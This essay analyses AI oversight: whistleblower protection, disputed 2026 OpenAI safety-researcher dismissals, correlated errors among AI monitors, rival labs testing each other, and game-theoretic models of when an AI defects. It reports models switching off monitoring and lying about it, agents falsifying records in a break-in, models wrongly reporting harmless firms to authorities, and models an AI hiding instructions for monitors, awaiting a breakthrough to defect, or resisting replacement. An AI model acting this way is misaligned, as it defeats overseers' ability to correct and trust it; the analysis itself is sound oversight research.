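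Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them into resigning or substantially changed their duties. Financial rewards made employees more likely to come forward. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers, usually 15% to 30%, and much of health care falls under this law. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries.

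Most people who report something at work probably fare better than that. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a 2013 survey in which 21% of American whistleblowers reported retribution. Such surveys cover all sorts of complaints, most far smaller than a fraud that makes the news. They also note that federal employees reported more retaliation in 1992 than in 1980, although Congress had strengthened whistleblowers' legal protection in between. Better protection may have encouraged riskier reports, so the rise doesn't prove that the law failed.

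Later research supports the idea that fear keeps people quiet. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that workers reported more safety violations after their state made unemployment benefits more generous, which makes losing a job less frightening. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that companies whose staff made more use of internal hotlines later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. This is only a correlation, and companies that welcome complaints may be better run in other ways.

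*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), an earlier version of the retaliation paper, gives the example of the auction site eBay, where people feared that leaving a bad rating would get them one in return. In one study, 99.1% of ratings were positive. An AI researcher may have much more to lose than a rating. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

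### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on a 2025 paper that urged companies to keep their models' chains of thought readable. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

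That summer, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model think for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, wrote a similar proposal with colleagues, and discussed their version with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets from his draft before sharing it.

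Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs. The two wrote to each other on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for a leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on. A week later the company called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

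Each of them describes a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang says the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked for that access to be removed almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking to the press.

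In an open letter on 8 October, the fired OpenAI safety researchers wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI's version is much less specific. It said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, that the breach went beyond what their letter described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It told Forlini it had found a "pattern of misconduct". A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason, and that it had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. In the statement reprinted in The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI's research leaders said they generally keep individual employment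 matters private, and agreed with the letter that it should remain possible to monitor models.

One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. Six weeks later, OpenAI instead invited METR inside, though with less access than Sam Altman had promised.

If the researchers are right, OpenAI carried out the threat in the model. After an outside investigation embarrassed it, the company punished people with obvious links to the investigators. If OpenAI is right, it punished people for being careless with valuable secrets, and researchers who follow the rules have nothing to fear. I don't think the public evidence settles which account is right. OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't lawfully or decently publish, but we would also expect it to stay silent if it had none.

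A colleague deciding whether to speak to an assessor can't settle it either. Suppose she would lose 50 if dismissed and gain 4 by speaking. She stays quiet if she thinks speaking raises her chance of dismissal by more than 8 percentage points. Whichever account is true, seeing three people leave after contact with outsiders raises her estimate, unless she can find out what they did wrong. Korbak, who is not a neutral witness, says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties. That fear would be reasonable.

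Clear rules would lower her estimate, and the three asked for them in their letter. thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreement with the letter reassures nobody, because the company would have agreed whether or not it meant it. Staff would need to see it do something hard to fake, such as visibly rewarding people who work with outsiders. The same post discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputed. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly what he was accused of, and thezvi thinks being specific made OpenAI look worse. A company that learned from this would give vaguer reasons next time, which would protect it but leave everyone else unsure what is allowed.

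The phone searches also matter for the model, because random investigations protect people who report only if the company can't find out who spoke by other means. Once it can read the messages, or treats disappearing messages as suspicious, it can punish only the people who talked.

The terms for the new assessors have a similar flaw. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it talks in any depth with staff who are not on the approved list, so an employee who approaches Apollo is exposed before anyone has investigated. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. The assessors could protect sources better by interviewing a random selection of staff every month, so that OpenAI couldn't tell from an interview who had asked for one.

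### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers to retaliate against covered employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or internal compliance officers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, and one who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees, according to the official digest on CalMatters.

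The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the reporter gets monthly updates on any investigation, and officers and directors get a summary of reports and responses every quarter. The quarterly summary makes it harder for executives to keep a warning from the board.

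The gaps are large, however:

- **Who can report.** The act covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who stumbles on a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.
- **What they can report.** Sayidali and colleagues note that a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A warning that agents might break into another company's servers could fall short of that.
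- **Whom they can tell.** Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.
- **What they gain.** The act pays no reward, although rewards seem to have drawn out many of the health-care whistleblowers.

Bullock has a point about private organisations. If any employee could hand model designs to any nonprofit that called itself a safety group, companies would let their own staff see less. A narrower rule could protect what staff tell an assessor their employer has already given access, as long as the assessor is bound to keep it confidential. That rule would have covered Korbak's official conversations with METR, though perhaps not the ones on Signal.

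SB 53 also doesn't require investigations when no one has reported anything. It only obliges developers to handle reports, so the manager of a four-person team can still infer from an investigation that one of the other three complained. A board could fix this itself by ordering some investigations at random.

Federal bills would go further in some respects. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law and the danger isn't catastrophic. Grassley tried to hurry it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A broader House draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. It would also block state rules on AI development for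 three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

### AI systems that report people

An AI agent that does a company's paperwork may be the only witness to a fraud. It has no career for an executive to threaten, but its developer can train it not to report fraud or give it no way to send a message.

In tests, models have tried to report people. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional drug company and found falsified trial data. The model had an email tool and a prompt that urged it to act boldly on its values, and it emailed regulators and the press. Anthropic said the behavior required unusually free access to tools and unusual instructions.

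Later that year Kushal Agrawal and colleagues tested models from several companies on a wider range of staged misconduct. Some model families reported it to outsiders far more often than others. Models reported much more often when the prompt encouraged moral behaviour. They reported less often when the task was harder, or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave them alternatives more obvious than contacting the authorities. This makes reporting a weak deterrent, since a fraudster who writes the prompt can leave out the moral encouragement. The models tested are also several generations old by now.

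False alarms are the main practical objection. When Anthropic tested models with its auditing tool Petri in 2025, some tried to report companies for plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the sea. In a simulation by Andon Labs, a model running a vending-machine business wrongly believed it had closed the business and reported a continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

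Even a low error rate would leave whoever received the reports with far more false ones than true ones. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and 10 of them involve serious misconduct. If the agents report half of the real cases and wrongly report 1 in 10,000 of the other tasks, they will file 5 true reports and about 100 false ones every day. A malicious user could add to the false reports by planting fake evidence against a rival.

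Developers have mostly told their models not to blow the whistle. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, listed whistleblowing among the goals that a model must not pursue for its own sake. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 accepted that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle. But it told Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgment was not good enough and society had not prepared for such reports. Claude could still raise concerns openly, refuse to help, or use a reporting channel that someone with authority had set up. At OpenAI, human reviewers read conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and they may refer an imminent threat to the police.

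The argument for letting AI systems report more is that a large fraud or an illegal seizure of power has always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk. If AI does their work and never reports anyone, that check disappears. This is a strong argument for giving AI systems some channel for reporting, but a much weaker one for letting a model write to the police on its own initiative, because a model that acts behind its operator's back when it believes it is right will also do so when it is mistaken.

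Models' reports can also be unreliable. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* mentions two cases that OpenAI disclosed in which its models switched off monitoring during a task. In one, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it.

A sensible compromise is a channel that the developer doesn't control alone. The AI system could send its concern to a named board member and an outside assessor at the same time, and people would decide what to do. Under the retaliation model, this channel would also give human reporters some protection. If AI reports prompted some investigations, an investigation would no longer prove that an employee had talked. Even false alarms would help, provided that nobody told the executive where each alarm came from.

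### Would reporting deter misconduct?

The number of reports doesn't show whether insiders are reporting the misconduct they see, because few reports may mean that people are behaving well or that they are too scared to report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that under a single policy, any level of reporting is consistent with any level of misconduct. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated in 2023 that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They based this on the frauds that surfaced after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and its clients had to hire new auditors, who examined their books afresh.

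There is some evidence that acting on information changes behaviour. In Punjab, researchers sent senior health officials reports that highlighted poorly performing public clinics, and flagging a clinic cut later absenteeism there by 18%. The study tested only whether reports have an effect once they arrive, since nobody at the clinics had to risk speaking up.

The board can learn more by comparing two policies if it raises both rates of investigation in the same proportion, so that an investigation reveals no more about the reporter than before. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that misconduct then falls by at least as much as the share of reports changes.

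Suppose a large developer randomly divides its teams into two groups. In the first group, the board investigates 20% of teams whose monitors report misconduct and 4% of teams whose monitors don't. In the second, it investigates 50% and 10%, so a report makes an investigation five times as likely in both groups. After a year, long enough for managers to adjust their threats, monitors report misconduct in 12% of teams in the first group and 5% in the second. The board can then conclude, without verifying any reports, that investigating more often reduced the share of teams that misbehave by at least 7 percentage points.

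The result would mean nothing if the board had raised only its response to reports, from 20% to 50%, and left its response to silence at 4%. Reports might then fall by the same 7 points because an investigation would point more clearly to whoever had reported.

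## Do extra monitors add independent checks?

A second monitor may catch a violation that the first overlooks, is afraid to report, or takes a bribe to ignore. How much the second one helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things.

Suppose each monitor misses 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, both miss the same violation 1% of the time. Correlation measures how far the errors coincide, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for two monitors that always miss the same violations. If each misses a share *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

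*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.5, both monitors miss 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, of violations. Adding the second monitor roughly halves the number of missed violations, whereas an independent monitor would cut it by 90%.

A third monitor may add almost nothing. Two monitors would jointly miss 5.5% of violations if every monitor missed the same 5.3% and a random 5% of the rest. Using three monitors, or even a hundred, would then lower the joint miss rate only to about 5.3%.

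Statisticians also describe shared errors with an effective number of monitors, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *n* is the actual number and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten monitors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises the effective number above 2. The formula measures how much is gained by averaging verdicts, not the chance that every monitor misses the same problem.

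### Leaving it to somebody else

That arithmetic depends on monitors trying as hard in a group as they would alone. In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game he called the volunteer's dilemma, which shows why they might not.

Suppose several observers see the same violation. Each gains 1 if anybody reports it, and whoever reports loses 0.2, in effort or in trouble with the developer. A lone observer reports, because 0.8 is better than 0. With more observers, each would prefer that someone else report it. In the equilibrium where all behave alike, each stays silent with a probability *s* that makes reporting and silence equally good. Reporting yields 0.8. Silence yields 1 unless the other *n* − 1 observers are also silent, so its average payoff is 1 − *s*^(*n* − 1). These are equal when *s*^(*n* − 1) = 0.2, and the chance that nobody reports is *s*^*n*.

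| Observers | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | Nearly 20% |

OpenAI's four embedded assessors could face this problem if they all saw the same fault and each hoped that another would risk annoying the company. With these payoffs, the chance that all four stayed silent would be about 12%.

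People in laboratory games do better than the table predicts. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith reported in 2017 that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. So the claim that extra monitors make each one less diligent has better support than the claim that they make the whole group worse.

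### Safeguards that cause accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. His reasons included that guards may shirk and that a safeguard is also a new part that can fail. In 1966, a piece of metal from a safety device broke loose inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

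Adding guards can also add risk. If each guard has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and one corrupt guard is enough to let a thief in, the risk is 1% with one guard and almost 5% with five. An AI company takes a similar risk whenever it gives another evaluator access to an unreleased model. An AI monitor adds another weak point, because an agent could hide instructions in the logs that the monitor reads.

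Sagan's third worry was that people who feel protected take more risks. Suppose a developer runs agents that commit 100 violations a month, and its one monitor misses 10 of them. The developer adds a second monitor, which cuts the share missed to 5.5%, and feels safe enough to run twice as many agents. The agents now commit 200 violations a month and the two monitors miss 11, one more than the single monitor missed before.

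Extra monitors can still be useful, depending on how a group organises them. Making one observer responsible solves the volunteer's dilemma, because the game also has an equilibrium in which one particular observer always reports and the others never do, but it removes the second check. To keep that check, a group can require each monitor to read the whole log and file a verdict before seeing anyone else's, and pay each for its own accuracy. In the example, a bonus of just over 0.2 for a correct report makes reporting the better choice whatever the others do. The group could use planted faults of the kind Rahman proposed to identify which monitors had earned the bonus, provided that somebody trustworthy planted the faults and paid the monitors.

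Monitors can also work from different evidence. One might read an agent's chain of thought while another watches the traffic leaving the network. Two monitors reading the records that agents falsified during the Hugging Face break-in could both have been fooled, but network traffic might have exposed the agents. Each monitor then sees less and will miss more by itself, but the two together can miss less. Two monitors that each miss 20% independently will both miss only 4%, compared with 5.5% in the first example.

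### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

The obvious way to vary AI monitors is to use models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models vary by comparing their wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often than others. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

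In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found the same pattern in a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

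The questions' ambiguity partly explains this, since people disagree about many of them. But Kohli's effective number for human annotators on the same dataset was 5.8, so ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation. Adding more models hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li ran 32 models on similar tasks in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) and got only about two effective votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the most relevant test. It had newer models pick the better of two answers, a task closer to oversight. The table gives the results on 400 pairs.

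| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Eleven models (all of the above) | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their correlation was 0.60. Using a second monitor from another company therefore added very little independence in this test. Across all six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs of models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

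A strong monitor can be better paired with a weaker model than with another strong one. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of 0.07. Suppose two strong monitors are each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. Both are then wrong in 4.8% of cases. Replacing one with a weak monitor that is wrong in 34% of cases, at a correlation of 0.07, lowers that to 3.6%. But the mixed pair disagrees in about 35% of cases, compared with about 6% for the two strong monitors, and somebody has to settle each disagreement.

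A group that can investigate disagreements between its monitors shouldn't rely on majority votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. An overseer who investigates whenever any monitor objects can catch some problems that a majority vote would miss, but will also have to deal with more false alarms. If 15 monitors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless logs, independently of one another, someone will have to examine about 14% of all harmless logs.

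All these experiments used questions with agreed answers. Models may share more or fewer blind spots when they look for misconduct in a long log.

### Do models favour models like themselves?

Shared errors also distort how one model grades another. A judge model that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

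Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a similarity score,

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A score of 0 means that the models are no more alike than that. Nine models then marked answers by 39 others to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

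In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%).

The judges were open models from 2024, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current systems. However, Goel and colleagues found that across 130 models, errors became more alike as models became more capable.

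A developer that uses its own model to monitor its own agents risks the monitor both favouring the agents and overlooking the same things they do. Another company's model should be less inclined to favour the agents, and its maker has not had a chance to train the two to cover for each other. This is an improvement even if the two models still overlook many of the same things.

### What happened when rivals tested each other

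A rival company can offer its own researchers and tests as well as a different model, and it has a commercial reason to find faults. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models, and published the results on the same day in August.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The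 Claude models were easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into breaking safety rules, and they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy.

These reports look fair. A company interested only in winning customers would not have praised o3, and one anxious to stay friendly would have left out the terrorism examples. However, the companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which also gave each a chance to object.

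Access was a bigger limitation. Both companies worked through the public developer interface, with some safety filters relaxed. Anthropic couldn't run tests that needed OpenAI's private reasoning text. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts, probably because Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. Claude also ran most of the simulated conversations and scored them, so to some extent the exercise replaced OpenAI's blind spots with Claude's.

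OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, and that Anthropic's results for its reasoning models confirmed its own. It also valued having its models tested on scenarios outside its usual range, such as whistleblowing. This suggests that the second check was useful but partly redundant. Neither report gives the most important number, which is how many faults were new to the company that built the model.

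Bowman and colleagues expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They thought publishing test materials openly would reach more developers.

### The agreement that apparently lapsed

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed stress-testing each other's AI again, this time under a binding contract. The talks took place earlier in the year, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

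Reports differ on what became of the cross-testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described negotiations as still under way on 22 September. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan's account is second-hand, taken from a podcast summarising other reporting, but it fits better than Rai's with The Information's headline that the companies "neared" a deal. The agreement had probably lapsed before the public heard of it.

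Even if the companies had signed, the terms would have left large gaps. They excluded unreleased models, so a rival would have found faults only after customers had met them, and would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own internal tests. Deleting the data helps to prevent distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. But it also destroys the evidence that a third party would need to check the tester's report, which is the information attrition that worried Strulovici.

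Elon Musk wants rival AI companies to test each other's models before release, with government stepping in only as a last resort. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the idea in July 2026 in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Musk repeated it in September and named xAI (his own company), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies as participants. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he conceded his rivals had not accepted the proposal.

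AI companies have understandable reasons to hesitate before letting competitors test their models, since a tester learns where a model is strong and how its safeguards fail. They worry about leaks even with neutral evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says that they feared embedded staff could carry secrets to competitors, and discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Musk himself pointed out that a company that released a model after a rival's warning would face enormous liability. Companies would therefore have a reason to heed the warning, because a court could later act on it. Ehsan argues that this liability also makes companies reluctant to join voluntarily, since those that stay out have no written warnings to explain.

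Rivals also share interests that could make them go easy on each other. Suppose a company gains 6 units of business by publishing a serious fault in a competitor's model. It then loses 4 units because the competitor's next report on it is harsher, and another 3 because the public becomes more alarmed about AI in general. The company ends up 1 unit worse off, so it has a reason to keep quiet even without an agreement between the two. A contract could address this by requiring both companies to publish all their results on a fixed date, but it couldn't make them search thoroughly for faults.

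Closer ties would strengthen the temptation. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks. Lawyers warned that such coordination might break competition law if it amounted to limiting output. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought the companies needed no exemption.

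### One company's model watching another's

Some safety researchers have suggested making the check continuous. Competitors' models would monitor a company's AI as it worked, watching for catastrophic actions such as helping the company's leaders try to seize power. The leaders would find it harder to corrupt a monitor they hadn't trained.

Neither company would want to hand anything over to the other, so the first could send its code, and the second its monitoring model, to a secure server run by a third party. The second company would need proof that its model was only monitoring and wasn't helping a competitor with research. The first would need to know that alarms revealed nothing about its code. Cryptography might eventually provide both guarantees. Until then, the companies have to trust whoever runs the server, whose role would be much like that of the secret-keeper in Rahman's contract.

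A rival's model offers good protection against a developer that has tampered with its own monitor. Given the evidence that models share errors, it offers much less against misconduct that all leading models tend to miss. For such misconduct, a small model of a different type or a person reading different records may add more.

### Counting what the first monitor missed

Comparing two monitors' reports won't reveal how many violations both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose we apply this method to 1,000 violations, using two monitors that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. Each monitor finds 900 violations, including 855 that both find. The method estimates a total of 900 × 900/855, or about 947. Since the monitors found 945 between them, they appear to have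 missed only two. They actually missed 55, and the estimate is wrong because the method assumes their errors are independent.

Researchers therefore need some logs where they already know whether misconduct occurred. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the mistakes that judges share. For agents, this set should include both planted misconduct and real misconduct found by exhaustively searching logs.

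The most useful figure would be the share of the first monitor's misses that the second one catches. In the example, this share is 90% if errors are independent and 45% if their correlation is 0.5. A set of 1,000 known violations would contain about 100 that the first monitor missed, enough to measure the share to within about 10 percentage points. Researchers could give the same 100 cases to the developer's other models, a rival's model, a much smaller model and a human evaluator. They could also count each one's false alarms on harmless logs.

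Two variations would cover what that test leaves out. One is to tell half the monitors that they are working alone and the other half that someone else will read the same logs, which would show how much effort is lost to the volunteer's dilemma. The other is to include some violations by agents that know the first monitor and try to evade it, because they will choose the misconduct it is worst at detecting. A second monitor with the same weaknesses could seem useful against careless agents but catch almost none of the violations by evasive ones.

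## Will the AI go on gaining from cooperation as it grows more capable?

An AI that can evade its monitors risks less by breaking the rules, and a more capable one may also gain more. The earlier calculation for two parties that monitor each other used the same payoffs in every round, but an AI's payoffs can change. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained new options once they found a flaw in a server, and later models may find such flaws faster.

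### When the temptation outgrows the future

In each round, an AI does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting if

gain from defecting now ≤ *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × gain from cooperation in each later round.

The right-hand side is what the AI loses if its defection ends the cooperation. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a round and the discount factor, *δ*, is 0.9, so future cooperation is worth 9. The gain from defecting starts at 2 and grows by 20% a round. After eight rounds of growth it is 8.6, and after nine it is 10.3, so from then on the AI does better by defecting.

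That date depends on what else changes. If the AI's defection might go unnoticed, its expected loss is only part of the 9. Monitoring will probably get harder, since Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, found that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap between overseer and AI widens. But cooperation may also become more valuable to the AI.

| What else changes | Round of growth in which defecting becomes better |
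|---|---|
| Nothing | 9th |
| Monitors catch only half of defections | 5th |
| Monitors catch everything at first, then 10% less each round | 6th |
| The value of cooperation grows by 5% a round | 17th |
| The value of cooperation also grows by 20% a round | Never |

A trained model doesn't usually become more capable by itself, although new tools and wider access give it more options. Most gains in capability come when a developer replaces the model with a successor. If the model's goals don't extend to that successor, the prospect of replacement makes future cooperation less valuable to it. With a 30% chance of replacement each round, future cooperation is worth only 0.63/0.37 ≈ 1.7, less than the temptation the model faces at the start.

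### What happens if everyone knows the date?

The figure of 9 assumes that cooperation would otherwise last forever. If the developer can predict that the AI will defect in the ninth round of growth, it will shut the AI down or cut off its access before then. The AI then has no future to protect in the eighth round and will defect for the 8.6. The developer can predict that too, so it will act a round earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation never begins unless each side has enough doubt about whether the other is purely selfish.

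Uncertainty about when a breakthrough will come can preserve cooperation. Suppose the temptation stays at 2 until a breakthrough makes it irresistible, and the chance of a breakthrough before the next round is always 10%. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, future cooperation is worth 0.81/0.19 = 4.3. That is more than 2, so the AI cooperates for now. It would do so for any chance of a breakthrough up to about 26% a round.

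But the AI may also be waiting for the breakthrough. If defecting will then gain it 20, that prospect adds 9.5 to the value of staying in place, more than twice what cooperation adds. This AI could have a perfect record of cooperation and still defect at the first good opportunity.

The developer must also accept the risk. If it gains 1 in every round of cooperation and loses *L* when the AI defects, continuing is worthwhile only if 0.9 − 0.1*L* is positive, so *L* must be less than 9. A developer that expected a catastrophe would stop if it would bear the loss itself. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result for a single encounter in which a human either trusts or preempts an AI and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would gain by fighting a human who trusts it, the human preempts, and conflict is the only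 equilibrium.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) argues that rapid jumps in AI capability make it hard for either side to strike a credible bargain, and suggests measuring capabilities better and capping their growth. Better measurement could itself start the unravelling if it produced a good forecast of when the AI will stop gaining from cooperation. But ignorance is also dangerous, since *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) concludes that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power. A cap looks more promising, since in the example it would only have to keep the temptation below 9.

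### Trade as a reason not to fight

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) argues that conflict is the default between people and AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. A company that owns such an AI would rather replace it with one that serves it better, and the law allows this. The AI has reason to resist, and to expect that governments will side with the company. In the paper's model, "attack" means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting an AI down or retraining it. Each cell of the payoff table gives the humans' payoff, then the AI's.

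| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then exchange a vaccine design for computing time. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides can keep making new ones. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges bring each side 5,001, more than either could get by attacking. Rights would also make fines possible, since an AI without property can't pay one.

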